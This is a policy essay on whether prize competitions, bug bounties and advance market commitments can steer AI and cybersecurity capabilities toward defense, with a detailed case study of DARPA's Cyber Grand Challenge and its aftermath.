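# Can prize competitions deliberately tilt AI capabilities toward defense?

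## What would it mean for a prize to favor defense?

Differential technological development is the policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. A prize competition is one way to attempt this. A sponsor promises money to whoever builds a particular tool, such as software that automatically repairs security flaws or a detector for faked voices, in the hope that it will tilt capabilities toward defense, meaning that it will help defenders more than attackers.

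Such contests have become more common. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, counted 17 US federal prize competitions on AI and computer security in 2020, worth $5.8 million, and 27 in 2024, worth over $36 million. The Department of Defense provided nearly $33 million of the 2024 total. The count covers anything that touches AI, including an Army series tied to electronic warfare, so the increase doesn't necessarily reflect more interest in defense.

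### Where the idea comes from

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) named this policy "differential technological development". He argued that somebody will probably develop any technology with large commercial potential, even if it is banned, and that for a few technologies a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But people can influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom proposed holding back dangerous technologies and bringing forward beneficial ones, especially "those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". For example, vaccines, sensors and protective gear should come before biological weapons. Prizes can only help bring beneficial technologies forward, since they don't pay people to leave dangerous ones unbuilt.

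Bostrom also set a standard that many prizes will struggle to meet. Under it, advances that help offense and defense equally are neutral for security, unless a country one regards as responsible makes them. A contest can therefore produce remarkable technology without favoring defense.

Twenty years later Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into advice for research funders and regulators. Their model was clean energy, where governments pushed one set of technologies forward to limit the harm from another. They separate risk-increasing technologies, which a government might delay or halt, from risk-reducing ones, which it might advance. The risk-reducing group has three members, and Anders Sandberg, one of the co-authors, gives examples in a later chapter, Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*:

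- Safety technologies modify the dangerous thing itself, as coded locks on nuclear weapons do.
- Defensive technologies leave it alone and reduce the damage. Sandberg's example is the seat belt. A patch, meaning a change to a program's code that removes a security flaw, belongs here too: attackers keep their tools and lose something to use them on.
- Substitute technologies deliver the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does in place of coal.

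According to Sandbrink and colleagues, favoring defense requires that people can foresee what a technology will do and can change when it arrives. They find that both are "sometimes viable".

Vitalik Buterin, cofounder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, brought the idea to a wider public in late 2023 with his essay "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin calls his version d/acc, or defensive accelerationism. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) restates it as building technologies that shift the balance toward defense without giving more power to central authorities. The condition about central authorities makes d/acc stricter than Bostrom's policy. Bostrom might accept a scheme that reserved a powerful flaw-finding tool for a dozen large companies, but Buterin would probably object to it.

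Buterin also argues for funding defensive tools that anyone may use for free, because they help very large groups of people and often have no business model. The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety researchers, who replied that if very powerful AI is only a few years away, speeding up the good things takes too long, and governments must also slow down the bad ones. Buterin responded by discussing legal liability and, if that proved too weak, a way to temporarily cut the world's available computing power, neither of which a prize can impose.

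### Three ways to pay

A challenge prize is money promised in advance to whoever best meets a stated goal. The sponsor is often a government agency, sometimes with a company as partner. It usually pays at the end and only for success, so the entrants bear the cost of failure. The sums can be tiny. In 2020, one US agency offered $20,000 in total for software to review license agreements, and was able to license the three winning entries. CSET reports that 814 federal prize competitions between 2010 and 2020 paid out about $243 million, compared with $1.3 trillion of federal research spending, and presents this as a bargain. But at about 0.02% of that spending, prizes are a small tool for steering research.

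A grand challenge is a large prize competition, usually public and run over years, that aims to start a new field of technology. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has run two on automated software repair: the Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, and the later AI Cyber Challenge. Cary (2021), in *Robot Hacking Games*, notes that the format does not suit annual repetition. It is meant to spur innovation and find the best technology in a field at one moment. The later development and use of that technology depend on other people and other budgets.

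A bug bounty is a standing offer, usually from the software's maker, to pay outsiders for each valid security flaw they report. Unlike a challenge prize, it has no deadline and no single winner, and the company pays once it has checked the report. Mosk (2026) reports in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that about 7,200 outside people and teams received credit for at least one flaw in 2024. A bounty pays for information about a flaw in one program rather than for a tool or a demonstration, and both attackers and defenders can use that information until users have installed a repair.

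### The life of one flaw

A small piece of open-source software that opens image files might have only one maintainer, a volunteer who decides which changes to accept. Thousands of phone apps and websites might include its code.

Each image begins with a count of the colors that follow. The program reserves memory for 256 colors, then copies in as many as the count specifies, without checking that they fit. If the count is 300, the program writes past the end of the reserved memory. This is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use, and in this story it has been in the code for six years.

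Somebody finds the flaw by fuzzing, which means feeding the program millions of slightly damaged images and watching for the ones that make it fail. An AI model might instead find it by reading the program's code. Mosk describes how Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic released only to selected organizations in April 2026, reads code, forms hypotheses about where it might break and tests them. Either way, the result is one small image that crashes the program every time. This image, the proof of vulnerability, shows that the flaw is real, but so far it does nothing worse than crash an image viewer.

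Up to this point nobody could tell from the work whether the finder is a criminal or a volunteer. Now the paths part.

To write an exploit, an attacker studies what lies in memory just past the 256th color and chooses the extra colors so that the program runs the attacker's instructions instead of crashing. The flaw is called a zero-day while the maintainer doesn't know about it, and users have no patch to install.

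In coordinated disclosure, a defender sends the crashing image privately to the maintainer and keeps quiet until there has been time for a repair. The *CERT Guide to CVD*, from CERT/CC, a center that has coordinated such reports since 1988, describes the stages that follow. An analyst checks the report and ranks it against others, a step called triage. Someone develops and tests a fix, in this case a single line that rejects any file with more than 256 colors. The maintainer tells the public. Then everyone who runs the software has to install the new version, and every app that contains a copy has to be updated.

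The public announcement is dangerous because anyone who compares the old code with the new can see the added check and work backward to the flaw. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) collects several measurements of exploitation. Bilge and Dumitraş found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before disclosure, for 312 days on average, and saw the volume of attacks rise by as much as five orders of magnitude after disclosure. Charrier and Weiner tracked 138 exploited vulnerabilities disclosed in 2023. Attackers had used 97 of them as zero-days, and the average time to exploit was five days, while few organizations install patches that quickly. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that slower organizations will get only part of the benefit of AI defenses because of old code and organizational inertia.

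### What the two sides share

Finding and proving a flaw helps both attackers and defenders, and only exploiting or patching it helps just one side. Cary observes that both sides want to automate discovery, and that DARPA's 2016 contest combined discovery, patching and exploitation because all three rely on similar techniques. So a prize for better flaw-finding, even one announced as defensive, pays for something attackers also want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same warning about defensive AI in general.

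A capability that helps both attackers and defenders may not help them equally. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an attacker may need only one critical flaw, while a defender who wants to guarantee security must find and patch them all. But an attack usually takes several actions, and defenders can catch any one of them.

A hypothetical example shows how the effect of a flaw-finding tool depends on who has it and how many flaws each side already finds. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. In a year, attackers find a share *a* of them, and defenders independently find and repair a share *d*. Attackers are left with 100 × *a* × (1 − *d*) usable flaws. If *a* is 10% and *d* is 20%, that makes 8. If both sides get a tool that doubles both shares, the number rises to 12. A second doubling, to 40% for attackers and 80% for defenders, brings it back to 8. If only defenders had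 the tool, the first doubling would have cut the number to 6.

The same calculation gives a much worse result if users install only half of the patches. The starting figure is then 9, and the fourfold tool raises it to 24. These figures are not estimates, because real flaws are not equally easy to find and the two sides do not search independently. But they show why a shared improvement in discovery can help attackers on balance, and why the outcome can depend on repair and installation.

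### Three tests for a prize

CSET writes of federal competitions that "There are rarely failures", because even a contest without a winner sets a benchmark for its field. Almost any prize succeeds by that standard, so a sponsor can't use it to judge whether defenders gained more than attackers. Three narrower tests are more useful.

Additionality is the share of a result that would not have occurred, or not as soon, without the prize. If a company's own engineers would have found the image flaw a week later, the bounty led to its discovery one week sooner. That week may matter a good deal if attackers were about to find the flaw too, but not otherwise, because, according to Mosk, finding a flaw is valuable only if attackers would otherwise have found and used it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the prize, so evidence has to come from comparison with similar work that had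 no prize.

Use by defenders covers whether companies run the winning tool after the prize is awarded, whether maintainers accept its patches, and whether users install them. Public data quickly becomes scarcer along these steps. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy searched open records for 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. They found a dated patch for 15.7% and could not establish when the vendor first learned of the problem for any of them. The date an organization installs a fix is private. Accepted patches and signed contracts therefore have to serve as proxies for safer computers, though they overstate the improvement.

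Leakage occurs when flaws, tools, ideas or skills pass from a contest to attackers. The crashing image might reach attackers before the patch is ready. Anyone, including attackers, can use a winning program released as open source, and a contestant can take a job with a military hacking unit. Ideas can also spread without theft. Cary documents that China began its own series of automated hacking contests in 2017, after DARPA's had caught the attention of Chinese policymakers. Attackers seldom publish their methods, so a lack of reported leakage is weak evidence that none took place.

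The tests depend on one another. A prize with no additionality cannot tilt capabilities toward defense or offense, because the same tools and leaks would have come anyway. A prize that produces a lot of new work does more harm than good if defenders ignore that work and attackers use it.

### Can anyone steer dual-use research?

The main doubt about the idea is that research useful for both attack and defense can't be steered toward either. One version of this doubt rests on Bostrom's technology completion conjecture. As Sandberg quotes it, unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If so, a prize for defense would only change the order in which capabilities arrive.

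Supporters of the policy accept much of this but answer that the order in which technologies are developed is what matters. According to a passage that Wen (2024) quotes, it also matters of a technology "when it is developed, by whom, and in what context". Sandberg says there was no strong reason for long sea voyages to come before vaccines, and argues that the opposite order would have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas. There is evidence that deliberate effort can change timing. Long support for solar power helped start a cycle in which the price of a panel fell by 20% each time the total shipped doubled. But a tool that finds security flaws works equally well for attackers, while a solar panel can't also be used as a coal plant.

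Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, argues in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) that one person's defensive technology is another's offensive one. Many analysts of Ronald Reagan's missile defense program, for example, thought it would make an American first strike more likely. Bostrom's own 2002 list of technologies to promote included surveillance and superintelligence, and Nielsen suspects that few people would now include superintelligence. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* starts from the more pessimistic assumption that nobody knows a technology's risk before inventing it. If that were always true, prize designers would have to guess which technologies to reward.

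Sandberg argues that steering has a better chance when the protective technology acts directly on the problem, people can judge success by plain criteria, and the work improves an existing technical core. General-purpose technologies fit these conditions poorly, while patching fits them well. For example, people can test whether a patch stops the malicious image from crashing the program and still lets ordinary images open. Sandberg also argues in favor of prizes that one willing sponsor is enough to start a protective technology, even if every other funder has misjudged it, just as one reckless developer is enough to bring a harmful technology into the world.

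The best recent evidence on steering a dual-use capability comes from controlling access rather than from prizes. Mythos Preview can both find and exploit flaws, and Anthropic gave it first to a selected group of large US firms for defensive work. Mosk compared these firms with Chinese technology firms that could not get the model. The firms with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, and the share that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch. The number exploited did not change, however, so this is good evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers, but weaker evidence that attackers became less effective.

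## When does a prize change what gets built?

A prize works by changing the decisions of people who could do the work. A team will enter a contest if

*chance of winning × prize + side benefits > cost of entering*

Suppose a sponsor offers $2 million for the best software that repairs flaws in medical devices, and an entry costs $500,000 to build. If all teams are equally likely to win and the prize is the only reward, three teams can each expect $667,000, so entering is profitable. With four teams, each breaks even. A fifth would lower expected winnings to $400,000 each, so it stays out. If side benefits, such as reputation and later sales, are worth $200,000 to each team, a team needs only $300,000 in expected winnings to break even. Six teams then enter and spend $3 million in total, $1 million more than the prize.

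Real contests can be even more lopsided. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) reports that 26 teams spent over $100 million competing for the $10 million X Prize for suborbital spaceflight. Since their combined spending was more than ten times the prize, the teams must have expected large side benefits or overrated their chances.

But a team may enter with work it would have done anyway. If it expects to sell its repair software for $600,000, it will build the software with or without a contest. A team that expects only $100,000 in sales won't build it for the market, but will if a one-in-four chance of winning the prize raises its expected income to $600,000. The prize changes only the second team's decision. So prizes should add most where a tool would do a lot of good but earn little, as with free software for volunteer maintainers.

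CSET describes one group that had never considered applying its technology to opioid-related problems before it entered a federal contest in 2020. The group later set up a full research program in the area. This is unusually direct evidence that a contest led to work that would not have happened otherwise, although it comes from a participant's own account.

### What more entrants do to effort

Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, argues that a sponsor might hold a contest instead of hiring a researcher because the sponsor often can't observe how hard researchers work, and a court can't verify the quality of what they produce. A contract therefore can't depend on either. In a research tournament, as economists call such a contest, the sponsor only has to pick the best result. Taylor also argued against letting everyone enter, because each researcher makes less effort as the number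 of rivals grows.

Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026), in *Search Contests*, found an error in the derivation behind that argument: effort can rise or fall with entry. In their model each team pays a fixed cost per attempt and stops when it has a good enough result, and the best result wins. If teams can make as many attempts as they like, the chance that any one attempt is good enough equals the number of teams times the cost per attempt, divided by the prize. With a $2 million prize and attempts that cost $50,000 each, the formula gives:

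| Teams | Each team stops at a result in the top | Average attempts per team | Total attempts | Expected percentile of the winning result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 20 | 40 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 10% | 10 | 40 | 98.0 |
| 10 | 25% | 4 | 40 | 97.7 |

Taylor's conclusion holds here, and two teams are best. The 40 attempts cost $2 million, so the teams together spend as much as the prize is worth. But the winning result is only slightly worse with ten teams than with two.

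Most contests have a deadline, which limits the number of attempts. Ozdenoren and Erkurt show that if each attempt also takes little effort, an extra rival can make each team keep trying for a better result. An extra rival has the opposite effect in large fields, where the chance of winning becomes too small. A larger field can still be worthwhile if the best results are far better than typical ones. With AI coding agents, each attempt takes less effort, which should weaken the case for keeping contests small.

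The entrants' skill matters too. Fullerton and McAfee (1999) found that two competitors are best in a large class of contests between unequal teams, and proposed an auction to select the most qualified. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, studied 2,775 contestants in 755 software contests that assigned competitors at random. Most contestants did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better. A sponsor who needs one exceptional program may therefore want many entrants.

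### Patents, contracts and promised purchases

*Intellectual Property* (Gallini and Scotchmer, 2002) compares prizes with patents and research contracts by asking what the sponsor knows. It credits *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (Wright, 1983) with the first formal treatment of this question.

Patents work well when only firms can judge what an invention will cost and what it will be worth. A firm that chooses badly loses its own money, and users rather than taxpayers pay for the invention. But a patent owner can charge a monopoly price, so fewer people use the invention. That is a serious drawback for a defensive tool, because every hospital that can't afford it remains exposed.

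A prize avoids monopoly pricing, but the sponsor has to know which result is worth paying for, though not who can produce it or how. Judging what a result is worth is easiest when the sponsor is also the customer, as with military equipment. If only one firm can do the work, a prize equal to the invention's value to society gives that firm the right incentive to invest. When several firms differ in ability, a single prize open to all may attract the wrong ones.

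Research contracts and grants usually pay costs as they arise, so a team without savings can take part. However, researchers could take the money and do little. Gallini and Scotchmer note that funders counter this by tying future grants to past success, which makes a grant work much like a prize.

A sponsor can also reward a good idea with the contract to carry it out. In the model from *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation* (Che, Iossa and Rey, 2020), this follow-on contract is the main incentive, and the buyer adds a cash prize only for particularly valuable innovations. This is because slightly favoring the innovator when awarding the contract costs the buyer very little but noticeably strengthens the incentive to innovate. The contract's advantage depends on suppliers knowing their own costs better than the buyer does; if the buyer knew them too, a cash prize alone would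 be best. For a defensive technology, a follow-on contract also puts the tool into use.

An advance market commitment rewards use even more directly. Sponsors promise to top up the price of a future product for each unit customers buy, and in return the producer agrees to keep its price low. The promise protects a firm that must invest before it can negotiate a price. For example, a firm may not build a vaccine factory if it foresees that buyers could later push for a price too low to repay the cost of building it.

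In *Advance Market Commitments* (2020), Kremer, Levin and Snyder review the first large trial, which they helped to design. Five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007 for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Firms could charge at most $3.50 a dose and received a share of the fund in proportion to the supply they promised. By 2018 the vaccines were reaching nearly half of the target children in the eligible countries.

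Nobody knows what would have happened without the commitment, so Kremer and colleagues make a rough comparison with the rotavirus vaccine, which international donors also bought for poor countries but without an advance commitment. Coverage in eligible countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. The pneumococcal vaccines were already in late-stage trials when donors made their pledge, so this is better evidence that a commitment can speed up production and use than that it can cause an invention.

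### A century of prizes for farm machinery

The best evidence on whether prizes cause inventions comes from much older competitions. Brunt and colleagues studied those held by the Royal Agricultural Society of England from 1839 to 1939, which attracted 15,032 entries and made 1,986 awards. The society announced its prizes a year in advance, and its engineers tested the machines, often on working farms. They could also withhold a prize, as they did in 1877, when no machine for binding sheaves of grain worked well enough to win the gold medal. A year later they awarded it to an improved model.

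The society might have chosen fields where invention was already speeding up, so counting inventions in the fields that had prizes isn't enough to show that the prizes worked. But from 1856 to 1872 it rotated its prizes through three groups of machinery on a fixed three-year schedule. Inventions were unlikely to follow the same schedule by coincidence, so a rise in a group's patents in the years it was eligible for prizes is reasonable evidence that the prizes caused the rise.

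Over the whole century, doubling the prize money in a category was associated with 7% more entries, and each additional medal with 12% more. The effect on patents was weaker, and for the full period Brunt and colleagues found none that they could distinguish from chance. During the rotation years, an additional medal was associated with 8% more patents, and with 18% more of the patents valuable enough for their owners to pay a £50 renewal fee. Doubling the prize money was associated with less than 1% more patents.

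Money probably mattered so little because the average cash prize covered only about a third of the sale price of a single machine. A medal, however, was excellent advertising. In the entry condition, most of the reward came from side benefits like this. A security company might also value an award from a respected agency as advertising, but a volunteer maintainer with nothing to sell would get less out of it.

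Some of the invention the prizes encouraged may have been redirected from other fields. The 2011 working paper found no significant tendency for inventors to switch fields in pursuit of prizes, and concluded that redirection could not explain the gains. The journal version, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012), concludes more cautiously that redirection explains part of them. Redirection can still help a sponsor who wants to favor defense. Moving engineers from attack tools to repair tools shifts the balance even when the total amount of invention stays the same, although moving them from one kind of defense to another changes little.

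*Prestige and Profit* reports less encouraging results from another British society, the Royal Society of Arts. It examines several thousand of the society's prizes from 1750 to 1850 and finds that inventors with commercially valuable ideas usually patented them and ignored the prizes. The society at first refused to reward patented inventions, while the agricultural society let entrants hold patents, which may explain some of the difference in results. A modern sponsor who requires winners to give away their software faces a similar problem, and may have to offer more to attract teams that could otherwise sell it.

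### What US federal competitions show

Crawford and Wulkan (2021), in *Federal Prize Competitions*, reviewed the 814 competitions that CSET counted between 2010 and 2020. Only 71 of them, with $21 million of the $243 million in prizes, concerned AI. Crawford and Wulkan associate three features with useful results:

- The reward reflects the time and resources that entrants must invest, although it need not be large or even in cash. One Air Force laboratory offered access to design tools valued at $10 million per license.
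- A winning entry has a quick route to a government contract. The Navy, for example, could award production contracts after its $1.3 million series on automated network defense.
- The contest connects entrants with professional networks, which can bring in more competitors and help them work together afterwards.

These recommendations are sensible, and the second fits the theory of follow-on contracts, but they come from selected examples. Crawford and Wulkan did not measure how many of the 814 competitions produced something that people later used, or compare competitions with and without these features. All four AI competitions they describe in detail had positive outcomes, according to the sponsoring agencies.

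A few sponsors have made part of the payment depend on use. The Environmental Protection Agency offered two $40,000 prizes for plans to use data from air-quality sensors. It paid half of each prize at the start and the other half after a year, once the winners had put their plans into practice. A health agency held back $40,000 of a $75,000 prize until the winning app had completed a pilot.

### Paying for discoveries buys discoveries

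When pay depends on only some parts of a job, people neglect the rest. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed this multitask problem in 1991. The standard example is a teacher who is paid based on test scores and so spends less time on anything the test doesn't cover.

Security work has the same problem. Suppose a team has 1,000 hours, needs 10 hours to find and prove a flaw, and needs another 30 to repair it. If a contest pays $1,000 for each proven flaw, the team will find 100 flaws and repair none. Adding $1,000 for each repair changes nothing, because searching still earns $100 an hour and repairing earns $33. If the contest pays only for flaws submitted with a working repair, the team will find and repair 25. The first contest finds four times as many flaws but leaves all of them for somebody else to fix. Bug bounties that pay only for reports have the same weakness.

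Even if the sponsor scores repairs and tests whether the patched software still works, the score may leave out whether a maintainer can understand the patch. Holmström and Milgrom showed that when an important part of a job is hard to measure, it can be better to weaken the rewards for the parts that are easy to measure, and that a fixed salary sometimes works better than any bonus. Their result is an argument for paying maintainers directly instead of offering a prize.

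Kremer and colleagues discuss a related danger with advance market commitments, which is that donors could pay for products that meet the technical specifications but that nobody wants. They propose that the countries using the vaccine pay part of the price, because those countries won't pay for something useless. A software contest could similarly count only patches that maintainers accept, since maintainers have to work with the patched code afterward.

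### Adding up the two sides

A simple formula brings together additionality, use by defenders and leakage. It is a bookkeeping device made up for this purpose, not a result from the economics literature:

*net effect = (added defensive value × share deployed) − (added offensive value × share leaked)*

"Added" means beyond what would have happened without the prize. The defensive value is the harm the new work would prevent if every defender used it, and the offensive value is the harm it would cause if every attacker had it. The two shares are the fractions of these values that defenders and attackers actually realize.

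Suppose a contest produces a tool that could prevent $100 million of damage a year in defenders' hands and cause $60 million a year in attackers' hands. If attackers cause half of the damage they could, or $30 million, the contest breaks even when defenders prevent 30% of the damage they could. At 20%, the contest does $10 million of net harm a year, and at 40% it does $10 million of net good.

If half of both values would have existed without the prize, the results shrink to a net harm or net benefit of $5 million. When the prize adds the same share of value on both sides, that share affects the size of the result but not its sign. But the shares may differ. If attackers could already buy a similar tool, the contest might add only $20 million to the offensive value, and even 20% deployment would leave a net benefit of $10 million.

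The formula leaves out the cost of the contest and doesn't show who gains and who loses. A large bank might install the tool while a small hospital suffers the attacks. The formula also treats the two shares as independent, although each installed patch makes a leaked flaw less useful to attackers.

Its most important omission is timing. Suppose defenders eventually deploy 40%, but attackers start using the tool a year earlier. The first year costs $30 million. Each later year brings a net gain of $10 million, so defenders need another three years to make up the loss, and the tool may be obsolete by then.

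## What did DARPA's first automated hacking contest leave behind?

From 2014 to 2016, DARPA ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for cyber reasoning systems, which find, prove and repair software vulnerabilities without human help. According to the program's web page, *Cyber Grand Challenge*, analysts could take months to write a patch by hand, and the delay favored attackers. DARPA hoped that machines would someday overturn this "attacker-dominated status quo", but warned that the first systems would not be able to defend working networks. It compared them to the driverless cars in its 2004 race, which weren't ready for the highway.

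Under DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014), teams could enter in two ways. DARPA paid some teams under research contracts while they built their systems. Others covered their own costs, but DARPA planned to give $750,000 to each of them that reached the final, and it claimed no rights to their software. The contest mixed contracts with prizes, so its results can't show what the prizes alone would have achieved.

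The systems worked on small programs that the organizers had written with deliberate flaws and that ran on DECREE, a very simple research operating system. Nobody used these programs outside the contest, so their flaws endangered nobody, but success on them was weak evidence of how the systems would perform on ordinary software. According to the Department of Defense's *DARPA*, a news report on the final, program manager Mike Walker told the audience that the flaws were less complex than real ones and that the systems needed a huge amount of engineering before they could guard real networks.

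More than 100 teams registered. LegitBS, the group that organized the human hacking contest at the DEF CON conference, reports that 28 took part in the qualifying event in June 2015, when the systems had 24 hours to analyze 131 programs. Seven teams went through:

- ForAllSecure, a startup from Carnegie Mellon University
- TECHx, from the software company GrammaTech and the University of Virginia
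- Shellphish, mostly graduate students from the University of California, Santa Barbara
- CodeJitsu, a team affiliated with the University of California, Berkeley
- Deep Red, engineers from the defense contractor Raytheon
- disekt, a group of hacking-contest regulars from Athens, Georgia
- CSDS, two researchers from the University of Idaho

The contest's final took place in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016. According to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event, the final lasted 96 rounds and a little over nine hours. The machines had no connection to the outside, and their builders could only watch. ForAllSecure's system, Mayhem, won the first prize of $2 million. TECHx's Xandra took $1 million and Shellphish's Mechaphish $750,000.

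### How attacks earned points

Each team had to keep identical copies of the same programs running on its own server while rivals tried to break into them. For each program in each round, a team's score was

*availability × security × evaluation × 100*

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and measured whether the program still worked after any repair. A patch lost points if it added more than 5% to the program's running time or memory use. Security was 2 if no rival broke into the program and 1 if any did. Evaluation was 1 plus the share of rivals whose copies the team broke into. The three scores were multiplied together and then by 100, so a team could earn at most 1 × 2 × 2 × 100, or 400 points.

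In *House Rules*, Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018) explain the design, which they helped create. They multiplied the three scores so that no team could win by excelling at only one task. But they also changed the rules between the qualifying event and the final, which made attack much more valuable. These are their scores for four strategies, before multiplying by 100. The scores for the final assume a single opponent that does nothing.

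| Strategy | Qualifying event | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the program and prove a flaw | 4 | 4 |
| Only repair | 2 | 2 |
| Only attack | 0 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 2 |

In the qualifying event, the organizers attacked every program with methods they knew would work. A team that blocked none of these attacks scored zero, however many flaws it had found. In the final, only rival teams attacked, so a team could leave its programs unrepaired and still get full marks if nobody broke in. A successful attack raised the attacker's score and halved the victim's security score.

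The final also required more demanding attacks. Crashing a program was enough in the qualifying event, but in the final a system had to either control the crash precisely, as a stand-in for running its own instructions on a rival's machine, or read secret data from memory. This is much closer to an exploit than the crashing image in the earlier example. Morris (2016) reported that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had warned that automated hacking was dangerous.

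Nobody can list every flaw in a program, so there was good reason to include attacks in a contest billed as defensive. Price and colleagues used them to measure whether a defense worked, and rivals could also examine each patched program for remaining holes. But the organizers could have run all the attacks themselves, as they had in the qualifying event, without paying teams to automate them.

### Why repair often didn't pay

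Installing a patch took the program out of service for one round, and the team scored zero for it. Price and colleagues meant this to imitate the cost of downtime.

Suppose a program stays in the game for ten rounds and its team never attacks anyone. If no rival can break in, the unpatched program earns 200 points a round, or 2,000 in total, and patching it in the first round reduces the total to 1,800. If a rival breaks in every round, the unpatched program earns only 1,000, and a first-round patch that works raises this to 1,800. So a working patch gains 800 points against a persistent attacker but loses 200 if there isn't one.

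Competitors in DARPA's contest proved only 20 of the 82 programs vulnerable, and Price and colleagues concluded that teams would have scored higher by patching only after a successful attack. That strategy would suit real defenders poorly, because they face far more than six possible attackers and may not notice a break-in.

The pseudonymous analyst fuzyll (2016), in *The Only Winning Move*, used DARPA's published data to work out what a system that did nothing at all would have scored:

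| System | Points |
|---|---|
| Perfect play | 568,800 |
| Mayhem (first) | 270,042 |
| Xandra (second) | 262,036 |
| Doing nothing | 258,500 |
| Mechaphish (third) | 254,452 |

By one estimate, a system that did nothing would have beaten five of the seven finalists. Mayhem received data too slowly and did nothing for about the last 30 rounds, but still won. The idle system's estimated score may be too high, since some attacks that failed against patched programs might have worked against unpatched ones.

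According to fuzyll, the contest was well designed, and the result came about because the problem was hard and the systems were incomplete. Price and colleagues are more critical of their own rules. They suggest that using known attacks in the final, as in the qualifying event, might have given teams more reason to defend themselves and better shown their ability to make repairs. Both explanations could be true, but only the second identifies something a future sponsor could change.

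Price and colleagues also describe tactics they had not wanted. One team's attacks left the victim's computer stuck in an endless loop, which could slow its other programs. Several teams hid back doors in their own patches so that a rival who copied a patch would be open to attack, but no rival reused one of these patched programs during the final. The organizers, whose maxim was "you get what you measure", had wanted repairs aimed at specific flaws, so they penalized extra memory and processing time to discourage general-purpose protections. Teams got around this by deleting filler that the organizers had added to the programs, which made room for those protections.

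### Mayhem against people

The next day Mayhem entered DEF CON's contest against 14 human teams and finished last. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) reports that it scored 72,047 points, less than 2% behind the team above it but far behind the winners' 113,555. Mayhem had been ahead of some teams for part of the contest, and it produced an exploit for a line of code that the winning team suspected was vulnerable but couldn't work out how to attack. David Brumley, a Carnegie Mellon professor who was ForAllSecure's chief executive, argues that machines had the advantage in precision and scale, while people were better at deciding where to look and inventing new kinds of attack.

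The systems were also unlike today's AI models. Cary notes that none of the finalists used machine learning, and that they followed reasoning procedures their builders had written. The contest is therefore better evidence about how prizes affect security research than about how they affect modern AI.

### How much was new?

Much of the research behind Mayhem came before the prize. Brumley writes that the Carnegie Mellon group had worked on automatic flaw-finding for over a decade. Its members founded ForAllSecure in 2012, and DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Portal Info* dates the contest's announcement to October 2013.

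The contest did change the technology, by Brumley's account. His team had concentrated on symbolic execution, which treats a program's input as an unknown and calculates which values would lead down each path through the code. While competing, the team found that combining this with fuzzing worked much better than either method alone. Fuzzing produced 67% of the final discoveries, often after symbolic execution had reached a promising part of the program. The team also had to automate patching, test each patch for lost speed or function, and decide whether to install it. This is reasonable evidence that the contest led to advances that would not have happened otherwise, although it comes from the winner, and DARPA's choice of tasks may have mattered as much as its money.

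### What the Pentagon bought

The victory helped ForAllSecure find a customer. According to CyberScoop's *The tech behind the DARPA Grand Challenge winner will now be used*, the Defense Department signed a two-year, seven-figure contract with the company in 2017 through its office for working with startups, now called the Defense Innovation Unit. The contract, part of a program named Voltron, specified only defensive uses. Brumley told CyberScoop that the contest was probably the first time the department had seen autonomous computer security. He also said the company had turned down several foreign military organizations. CSET puts the Defense Innovation Unit contract at $8 million and reports a later $45 million contract to deploy Mayhem across the department's networks.

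In ForAllSecure's 2020 announcement, *Mayhem Moves To Production With The Department Of Defense*, Brumley calls the larger figure, $45 million, a ceiling. Military and intelligence organizations could spend up to that amount on Mayhem under the contract, but they did not necessarily spend it all.

Some of them certainly used it. *DIU awards 45M contract for weapon systems cybersecurity* (Eversden, 2020) names two Air Force units, the Naval Sea Systems Command and an Army research center that had worked with the company while it developed the product. *Pentagon's Silicon Valley outfit seeks to shift from 'experimental' to 'transformative'* (Doubleday, 2020) reports the Defense Innovation Unit's statement that Voltron's tools could find unknown vulnerabilities in aircraft software within minutes. This is evidence that the tools could find flaws, but it doesn't show how many were fixed.

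Turning the contest system into a product took more than three years and ten versions. Brumley told Eversden that a contest entry only has to work for its developers, but a product has to work when somebody installs it at an unfamiliar site. The company also had to add tutorials. The prize didn't directly pay for any of this work, which supports the earlier argument for following a prize with a contract.

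### What happened to automatic repair

In 2017 Brumley told CyberScoop that the military was largely interested in Mayhem's "self-healing" abilities. By 2020, however, military users had advised the company to concentrate on finding vulnerabilities. It had also postponed fully automatic patching because lawyers thought that a customer who let Mayhem alter a vendor's software might break the license agreement or lose the right to support. The Defense Innovation Unit's catalog entry for the product, *ForAllSecure*, describes finding flaws and generating tests but does not mention patching.

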